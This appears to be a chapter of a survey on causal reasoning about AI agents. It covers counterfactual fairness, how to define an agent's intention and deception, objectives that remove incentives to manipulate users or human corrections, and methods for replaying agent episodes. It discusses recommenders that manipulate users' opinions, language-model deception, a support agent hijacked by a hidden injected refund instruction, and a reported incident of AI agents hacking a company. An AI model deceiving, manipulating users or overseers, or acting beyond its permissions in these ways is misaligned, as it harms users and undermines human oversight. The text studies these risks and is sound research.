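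Leaving the protected attribute out of the inputs, as is often proposed, does nothing here, and Kusner and colleagues describe a case where it makes things worse. People of one race are more likely to buy red cars but no more likely to have accidents. Aggressive drivers of every race also prefer red cars. An insurer who sets prices by colour alone will overcharge members of that race. If the relationships are linear, an insurer who uses both colour and race can subtract the part of the preference that race explains, and what remains measures aggression. Kusner and colleagues generally recommend inferring the background factors that the attribute doesn't affect and basing the decision on those.

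Another fix is to remove the input that carries the influence. Everitt and colleagues suggest this for a university that predicts applicants' grades, where race affects which school an applicant attended and the school affects her grades. Without the school as an input, the predictor has no incentive to respond to race, though it would use race again if it could infer race from another input. If we hide the user's interest in politics from the recommender, it has to choose one post for everybody. Rants earn 4.4 clicks on average and reports 3.8, so it shows everyone a rant. The recommender now treats men and women equally, but the same users as before end up with extreme opinions.

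We also can't tell from the records whether a policy is counterfactually fair, because that again depends on which coupling we choose. Suppose that 40% of men and 40% of women are interested in politics, so both sexes get rants equally often. If the same background factors make men and women interested, each person would have got the same post had they been of the other sex. But perhaps the upbringing that makes a man interested would have put him off politics as a woman. The records would then look the same, and the policy would be unfair to every interested man.

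Many critics object to the intervention itself. We saw earlier that "if she had been a man" could mean several different changes. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020) argues further that many of the supposed effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social status. Suppose a society expects women to look after children and employers pay them less as a result. A causal diagram would have an arrow from sex to that expectation, which implies that we could in principle change one without the other. But if the expectation is part of what being a woman means in that society, the two aren't separate mechanisms, and a submodel that changes only one of them doesn't describe anything.

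This seems to me a good objection to treating the answer as a discovery about the applicant or user. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) argues more modestly that the definition means nothing until we decide which counterfactual worlds to consider and how close they are to ours. Someone who accepts either criticism can still ask what the recommender would have done with a different entry in its database. That question has a clear answer, but it leaves out any unfairness that affected the user before her data reached the system.

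### What an agent intends

A control incentive is a fact about an agent's situation, but to say that the agent *intended* an outcome, we need to know why it acted.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from the idea that a person intends an outcome if he would not have acted had his action not affected it. In their example, Louis plants a bomb to kill his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance, and the bomb also kills Sibella, who is having lunch with Rufus. Louis would not have planted the bomb if it had no effect on Rufus, but he would have planted it even if it had no effect on Sibella, so he intends to kill only Rufus.

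The simple test fails if Louis wants both Rufus and Sibella dead. He would plant the bomb to kill Sibella even if Rufus were about to die of a heart attack, and to kill Rufus even if Sibella were, so the test implies that he intends neither death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore look for the smallest set of variables that together account for the action. Louis would stay at home if both were going to die anyway, but not if only one was, so he intends to affect both.

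Which results an agent intends also depends on what else we think the agent might have done. In another of their examples, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both results if the alternative was not working, but he intends only to impress his girlfriend if the alternative was a different job that pays the same and would please his parents.

Ward and colleagues adapt the definition so that it picks out particular outcomes as well as variables. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if making that outcome certain under some other action would make the other action at least as good. For an interested user, the recommender shows a rant and gets 8 clicks. We can ask how many it would get by showing a report instead:

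| Outcome we make certain | Clicks after a report | Did the recommender intend it? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | |
| Extreme opinion | 9 | Yes |
| Quarrels with friends | 5 | No |

If the user were going to become extreme anyway, the recommender would do better with a report, so making her extreme is part of the reason for the rant. The quarrels are a side effect. They are just as certain to follow, and a recommender with an accurate model would predict them, but it would have no reason to change its choice if they were going to happen anyway.

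Intention differs from a control incentive. Suppose the rant annoys the user, which reduces her clicks by one, and we add her annoyance to the diagram. The recommender has a control incentive on her annoyance, because it would get 9 clicks instead of 8 if she were only as annoyed as a report would have left her. But it doesn't intend to annoy her. The graphical test is the same for both concepts, so we can't tell them apart from the diagram alone.

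An agent also can't intend what it doesn't think it can influence. Ward and colleagues imagine a recommender whose goal is to keep its user watching. Sometimes she falls asleep with the app on, which is the best result for the recommender but has nothing to do with its choices. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner require an intended outcome to be the best one available, which implies that the recommender intends her to watch only when she is asleep. Ward and colleagues avoid this by making the outcome certain only in particular settings of the exogenous variables and requiring the set of settings to be as small as possible. They prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world.

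The agent's own model matters because it may be wrong. A man on his way to murder his uncle loses control of his car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. The man wanted his uncle dead and killed him, but he didn't intend to do it by running over that pedestrian.

Lawyers call this narrow sense of intention direct intent. Someone who bombs a plane to collect the insurance may not care whether the passengers die, but the law can treat their deaths as indirectly intended because they were almost certain to follow. So the fact that the recommender did not directly intend the quarrels would not be a defence.

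### From intention to deception

We usually can't inspect a system's model of the world, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural test. We change the environment to make an outcome certain, and if the agent then behaves differently, it had intended that outcome. The test agrees with the original definition if the agent acts optimally in every changed environment and departs from its default choice only for a strict gain. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the CoinRun agent, it still ran to the end of the level, so it had not been running there to get the coin. A second agent, trained with coins in many places, did change its behaviour.

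They also tried the test on GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. When a user said he might be having a heart attack and asked about aspirin, GPT-4 told him to call for help and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended him to get help. In another test, they told it to make the user say "banana". It dropped hints until he did, and kept hinting if he said "apple" instead.

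A third test shows how fragile the method is. GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive from French into English, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have recognized what the instructions were for until he named the explosive, or that naming it made GPT-4 give more weight to avoiding harm. This ambiguity arises because we can only make an outcome certain for a language model by telling it so, and the added words may change its answer for other reasons. These demonstrations used only a few prompts, so they establish little about GPT-4 and nothing about its successors.

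*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes a more systematic procedure for agents whose behaviour we can simulate. The procedure starts from a recorded episode and checks whether the agent had enough influence over the outcome for the question to make sense. If the evidence is unclear, it generates similar episodes and repeats the analysis until the evidence is strong enough or it reaches a limit.

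Ward and three co-authors had already used intention to define deception in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023). An agent deceives someone if it intentionally causes them to believe something false that it does not itself believe. They define belief by behaviour too: an agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed that the claim was true. Suppose the rant says, falsely, that crime has doubled. If users become extreme because they believe that claim, and the recommender doesn't believe it, then the recommender deceives them. If they become extreme only because of the angry tone, and the false belief is a by-product, then the recommender doesn't deceive them, although they are just as badly misinformed.

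Many later researchers leave intention out of their accounts of deception. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) does so because nobody has settled whether attributing intentions to language models is useful. *AI Deception* (2025) defines deception as signalling that systematically induces false beliefs that lead the receiver to act in the sender's favour. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) proposes a measure based on the listener's mistaken beliefs. This measure matched human judgements of deception better than four earlier ones, and training against it made models significantly less deceptive.

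These definitions are easier to apply, and they are enough if the only goal is for users to end up with true beliefs. But *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) points out that a model may repeat a common misconception because its training made those words likely, without any preference for misleading people. A definition based on effects can't distinguish that model from one that says false things because they mislead. The intention test was meant to predict what a model will do once the false statement no longer works, and that prediction depends on the distinction. The test still requires us to know what the model believes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains that this is hard because a language model's apparent beliefs change easily with context, and because the model readily treats a description of a situation as an instruction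 to play a role.

### Scoring an agent against an imagined world

We can train a recommender so that changing users' opinions does not increase its reward, rather than test whether it intends to change them. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding it for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the opinions the user held before any posts influenced her.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) generalize this idea in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call a part of the environment, such as a person's political beliefs, "delicate" if it is easy to manipulate and it is hard to say what we want for it. They score an action a by the utility it would produce if the delicate part developed as it would under a default action, ā. For the recommender, this score is C_{a, O_ā}. With a report as the default, an interested user's opinion counts as moderate whatever the recommender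 shows her, so a report scores 5 and a rant 4. For an uninterested user, the scores are 3 and 2. The recommender now shows everyone a report, which also makes it counterfactually fair.

An agent with this kind of objective can still react to the delicate part of its environment. In one of their examples, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point and a short one 10, but a person is blocking the short path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes her in. An agent whose score treats her as still standing on the path gains nothing by pushing her, and goes the long way. If she has already fallen in for some other reason, it takes the short path. (Nothing in its objective gives it a reason to help her out.)

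Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, builds the imagined world into the agent's planning. The agent learns a model of the real world, finds the best action in an altered version of that model, and then takes that action in the real world. If we deleted the arrow from posts to opinions in the planning model, the recommender would again choose reports. Holtman's own uses include an emergency stop button and a terminal through which people can correct the agent's goals. The altered model suppresses the agent's incentive to manipulate those corrections.

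All of these designs remove the incentive to cause an effect, but the effect can still occur. Suppose users enjoy rants, so that a rant adds one click instead of subtracting one. With opinions held moderate, a rant scores 6 and a report 5. The recommender shows rants to interested users because those users enjoy them, and their opinions become extreme just as before. Farquhar and colleagues say their method is safe only if the delicate part is "stable", meaning that an agent with no incentive to change it is unlikely to damage it. They see no general way to prove this.

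In the simulation used to test path-specific objectives, recommenders chose among 10 types of article for 10 types of user, and users became more interested in whatever they saw. Path-specific objectives slowed the drift in users' preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it. The simulation was not stable, since even random recommendations caused some drift. Outside a simulation, experiments can't identify these path-specific effects beyond a single time step, so designers also need extra assumptions about how different worlds are related.

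A penalty for side effects instead discourages the change whatever the motive. In the case where users enjoy rants, a rant earns 10 clicks from an interested user and a report earns 5, so any penalty above 5 for changing her opinion would stop the rants. But we have to decide what counts as a change. Suppose we subtract 3 points if a user's opinion at the end of the week differs from a baseline. One user is about to watch a debate that would change her mind. The recommender can show her a report, which earns 5 clicks, or a rant against the debate, which earns 4 and keeps her from being persuaded.

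| Baseline | Score for the report | Score for the rant |
|---|---|---|
| Her opinion at the start of the week | 5 − 3 = 2 | 4 |
| Her opinion if the recommender had done nothing | 5 | 4 − 3 = 1 |

If the penalty measures change from the user's starting opinion, it gives the recommender an incentive to manipulate her, even though it was meant to protect her from manipulation. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) calls this kind of incentive "interference". The no-action baseline, which is the opinion she would have had without the recommender, removes the incentive in this case but can create another problem, called offsetting. Suppose the recommender earns a reward for correcting a user's false belief. The correction moves her belief away from the baseline, so the recommender can then avoid the penalty by restoring the false belief.

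The paper's remedy for offsetting is to compare each action with doing nothing at that moment, so the agent isn't penalized for leaving the corrected belief alone. But then it also isn't penalized for damage that would follow from doing nothing. For example, if a platform plays rants automatically whenever its recommender does nothing, the recommender can let them play without penalty. Similarly, a driverless car that does nothing runs off the road. Following the road would be a better baseline for a car, but according to the paper, such defaults are hard to define for tasks in general.

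## What an AI agent would have done

To find out what an agent intended, we asked how it would have acted in slightly different circumstances. Accident investigators face similar questions. After OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, called for independent investigations of such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, these should cover whether an agent would have been willing to do something worse in other circumstances.

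Investigators who have the agent and its environment can restore the episode, change one condition and run it again. If they have only a record of what the agent did, they must infer what kind of agent it is from what they know about similar agents.

### Running the episode again

*Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya et al., 2020) describes a simulator for working out what an agent would have done. Earlier values and a random seed, the number from which a program generates its random numbers, determine the agent's memory, actions and observations, as well as the state of the world. The seed is the exogenous variable. An analyst can rewind an episode to any step, change something, and let it continue with the same seed.

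In one test, a tile of grass or sand at the start of a corridor shows the agent which way to turn at the end. An agent with an internal memory and an agent without one both turned the correct way almost every time. When the researchers pushed each agent to the opposite wall halfway along, the agent with a memory still chose correctly with probability 0.996. For the other agent, the probability fell to 0.107 after grass and 0.004 after sand, because it had been using its position in the corridor as a reminder. These figures are averages over many episodes, but the same simulator can also show what would have happened in a single episode.

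Restoring an episode exactly is hard. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved 24 states of an environment in which tools sometimes fail at random. They restored each state and compared what followed with the original run, using a fixed program in place of a language model. The restored copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

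The saved states did not include the program's position in its sequence of random numbers, so a tool that had worked in the original run could fail in the copy. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored the position too, all 24 states matched. The final grades never differed, so checking only them would not have revealed the problem.

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, found something similar when they reran the recorded code from 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps for testing agents. With the declared settings, 42 runs passed all their checks. When they reset the random number generator before every step, 68 did. Most of the difference came from printed details such as the expiry times of login credentials. When they compared only the databases and test results, 66 and 70 runs passed. That narrower comparison may be enough for rerunning fixed code,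 but a live agent could react to the different text. In one case, two replays passed every check, but the same request for a password-reset code then changed their databases in different ways.

We also have to decide how much of the past to change. Suppose an agent deleted a file by mistake and later failed its task. If we edit the transcript so that the agent never reads about the deletion, the file is still missing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that such an edit measures only the direct effect of what the agent reads. To find the total effect of the mistake, we would have to restart before the deletion. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) has a related limitation. It changes one of a chatbot's earlier replies and replays the user's recorded messages, although a real user might have answered the new reply differently.

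### Fresh samples

Many language models run on a company's servers, where outsiders cannot restore the random numbers used in a run. Shah (2026) notes in *Causal Agent Replay* that the models' output can vary even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness. Shah's method therefore keeps the steps before a chosen point, lets the agent decide again from there many times, and reports how often each outcome occurs.

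One of Shah's examples is a customer-support agent that reads a message containing a hidden instruction to issue a refund. It looks up the order, decides to refund it, and issues the refund. Suppose the agent decides on a refund 30% of the time and always carries out that decision. If we restart at the look-up or the decision, 30% of the new runs end in a refund, but if we restart after the decision, all of them do. The look-up seems to matter only because restarting there also repeats the decision. He therefore blames the last step at which deciding again still makes a clear difference. He has tested the method only on artificial models with known causes.

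Fresh sampling treats the agent's later choices in the two worlds as independent. It estimates how often an agent in this position would issue a refund, but not what this agent would have done with the same random numbers. It can also attribute a failure to a step that didn't cause it. *CausalFlow* (2026) holds a step responsible for a failure if at least one replacement, followed by a rerun of the later steps, leads to success. If one rerun in five succeeds by luck, a step that had no effect on the outcome still has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of being held responsible after five attempts.

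### Reusing the randomness behind a text

If we run a language model ourselves, we can save the random numbers used to generate its text. The model writes one token at a time, usually a word or part of a word. It calculates a probability for every possible token, and a separate procedure called a sampler uses those probabilities and a random number to pick one.

In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) use a Gumbel-max sampler and record the state of the random number generator at each token. They can then change a word and regenerate the rest of the text with the same random numbers. Suppose only two words are possible at some point, and the model picked one that had a probability of 0.6. If the change raises that probability to 0.7, the model is certain to pick the same word again, whereas with fresh random numbers it would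 do so 70% of the time. If the change lowers the probability to 0.3, the model picks the word again half the time, compared with 30% of the time with fresh random numbers.

One test of this used a story about a Captain Lyra, who finds a magical island but ends up alone. After she was renamed Maeve, a fresh sample departed from the original story after a few words. With the original random numbers, the story stayed the same for longer but ended differently, with the captain reunited with her lost love. In a larger test with 4,000 edited outputs from two models, reusing the random numbers kept the new text closer to the original than fresh sampling did.

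They also asked a model to invent census records, then changed each person's sex and regenerated the text that followed using the same random numbers. Men's incomes mostly stayed the same or fell, and women's stayed the same or rose, although the median income in the original records was the same for both sexes. Enough fresh samples would show the same average effect, but the shared random numbers are needed to say how a particular invented person's income would have changed.

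If nobody recorded the random numbers, we can infer them from the text. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) draws random scores that would have led the model to write the observed text, then reuses them with a version of the model whose weights have changed. Many sets of scores fit the same text, so the new text is one draw from a range of possible texts.

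They used this to check whether a narrow edit to a model has side effects. One edit was supposed to move the Louvre from Paris to Rome. Of 75 texts that had placed it in Paris, 54.6% now placed it in Rome and the rest still placed it in Paris. Many also changed in other ways. In one text, the museum's founder changed from a Bernard le Gendre to a Pope Hadrian, and the founding date from 1308 to 1108. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) instead uses inferred scores to control how closely a new text follows the original.

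These counterfactuals depend on the sampler. Another sampler could produce every text with the same probability and still give different counterfactuals, just as different couplings did for patients. Chatzi and colleagues know that their program uses Gumbel-max because they built it. Applying Gumbel-max to someone else's text means assuming that it describes how the text was produced, and Ravfogel and colleagues defend this assumption mainly by citing its long use in research on how people make choices.

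Reusing the same random numbers can also preserve an option's number rather than its meaning. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent in a text game that meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. Suppose we want to know what it would have done if it had met a lion in a different scene, where option 2 is to confront the animal. Reusing the random numbers makes the agent more likely to pick option 2 again, even though that is now the reckless choice. The paper's method instead labels the original choice as cautious and makes the cautious options in the new scene more likely.

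They tested this on 250 short biographies, using a model altered to write about women instead of men. When they reused the random numbers, the most likely profession changed in 40% of cases, compared with 4% when they carried over the profession. The 4% figure is low largely because they set the second method to preserve the profession. That method would be wrong for finding out whether the alteration itself changes people's professions. It predicts what an agent with the same trait would do, and the analyst has to choose the trait.

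### Judging an agent by others like it

We also have to rely on traits when we have no access to the agent. In an example from Déletang and colleagues, two rooms each contain a red pill and a green pill, and only one room's gate is open. An unknown agent goes in and takes the red pill. What would it have taken if the other gate had been open instead?

They trained one agent to collect red pills and another to collect green ones, and assumed that the unknown agent was equally likely to be of either type. Their results fit a model in which each type takes its favourite pill with probability 0.996. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the unknown agent prefers red is

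(0.5 × 0.996) / (0.5 × 0.996 + 0.5 × 0.004) = 0.996.

An agent that prefers red would take the red pill behind the other gate with probability 0.996, and one that prefers green would do so by mistake with probability 0.004. The answer is therefore 0.996 × 0.996 + 0.004 × 0.004 = 0.992. This treats mistakes behind the two gates as independent, but any other coupling would give an answer between 0.992 and 1. The range is narrow because an agent's type almost determines its choice.

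The answer depends much more on the population. Suppose some agents have no favourite colour and simply take the nearer pill, which is red in the open room and green in the other:

| Assumed population | Probability that the agent prefers red | Probability of red behind the other gate |
|---|---|---|
| Half prefer red, half prefer green | 0.996 | 0.992 |
| 1% prefer red, 99% prefer green | 0.716 | 0.714 |
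| A third prefer red, a third prefer green, a third take the nearer pill | 0.499 | 0.499 |

Even if we were badly wrong about how common the two colour preferences are, red would still be the better guess. But leaving out the third type makes us almost certain of a guess that is no better than a coin toss. Watching more episodes in the same room would not help, because agents that prefer red and agents that take the nearer pill behave identically there.

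Another experiment by Déletang and colleagues shows how easily this could happen. They trained an agent in mazes where the pill was always on the left if the floor was sand and on the right if it was grass. The agent seemed to be looking for the pill, since it went left with probability 0.996 when the pill was on the left. When they placed the pill independently of the floor, that probability fell to 0.536, because the agent had learned to follow the floor. An analyst whose reference population contained only pill-seekers would have had no reason to expect the drop.

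### How far behaviour limits the possibilities

Instead of relying on a population, we could assume that the agent is competent. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask what we can then conclude from its behaviour in one setting about its choices in another. Their main results assume that:

- The agent acts as if it had a structural causal model of its environment.
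- In the familiar setting, this model correctly predicts the effects of every available decision. They call this *grounding*.
- The agent chooses whatever its model says has the highest expected utility.
- We can observe that utility, and we have data on the outcomes of every decision.

In one example, a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B. In the familiar setting, 60% of patients recover with A and 40% with B. Blood pressure is healthy in 40% of patients. All of these patients recover with A, and half recover with B. The AI then moves to a setting where a second drug gives everyone healthy blood pressure. Which treatment will it choose?

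For patients whose blood pressure was healthy anyway, nothing changes. For the other 60%, the data show nothing about how they would respond with healthy blood pressure:

| Treatment | Recoveries we can count on | Recoveries that are possible | Recovery rate in the new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | Another 60% | 0.4 to 1 |
| B | 20% | Another 60% | 0.2 to 0.8 |

The advantage of A over B in the AI's own model could therefore be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8, so we can't rule out either choice. Bellot and colleagues give two models that fit all the data. In one, A cures 80% of patients in the new setting and B cures 20%. In the other, A cures 40% and B cures 80%. We don't know which of these, if either, the AI has learned.

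The bounds are more useful when the new setting resembles the old one. Suppose 90% of patients had healthy blood pressure to begin with, and again all of them recover with A and half recover with B. Then A must cure at least 90% in the new setting and B at most 55%, so the AI will choose A. At the other extreme, if the AI knows that some mechanism will change but nobody knows how, its past behaviour doesn't rule out any decision.

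Weaker assumptions widen the range. If the AI's predictions in the familiar setting may be off by up to 0.1, the advantage of A is between −0.55 and 0.88. The AI might also be pursuing its own measure of health instead of ours. If its measure indicates health in at least 90% of the cases where ours does, the range is −0.64 to 0.82. If we know nothing about how the two measures are related, the range is −1 to 1, which covers every possible value.

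Bellot and colleagues also ask whether an agent's behaviour reveals what it believes about fairness and harm. Behaviour doesn't reveal its beliefs about counterfactual fairness. Whatever we observe, the agent may believe that changing a person's group would have no effect on the outcome or a large one.

Behaviour does limit how much harm the agent expects to cause. On the comparative account, with B as the default, treatment A harms a patient if she would have recovered with B but doesn't recover with A. If p_A and p_B are the two recovery rates, the paper's definition implies that the share of patients harmed is between max{0, p_B − p_A} and min{p_B, 1 − p_A}. (The formula printed in the paper can't be right in general, because it would imply that A harms everyone if both treatments always worked.) With recovery rates of 60% for A and 40% for B, the share is between 0 and 40%. The blood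 pressure data narrow this range, provided the AI knows that neither treatment affects blood pressure. A can't harm the 40% of patients with healthy blood pressure, since they all recover with A. The other patients who recover with B make up only 20% of the total. The AI could therefore believe that A harms anywhere between 0 and 20% of its patients.

That range applies to the familiar setting, where the AI knows both recovery rates exactly. Once everyone takes the blood pressure drug, A still can't harm the 40% who were sure to recover with it, but it could harm any of the others. Two AIs with identical records could then both choose A, one believing that it harms nobody and the other believing that it harms almost 40% of patients.
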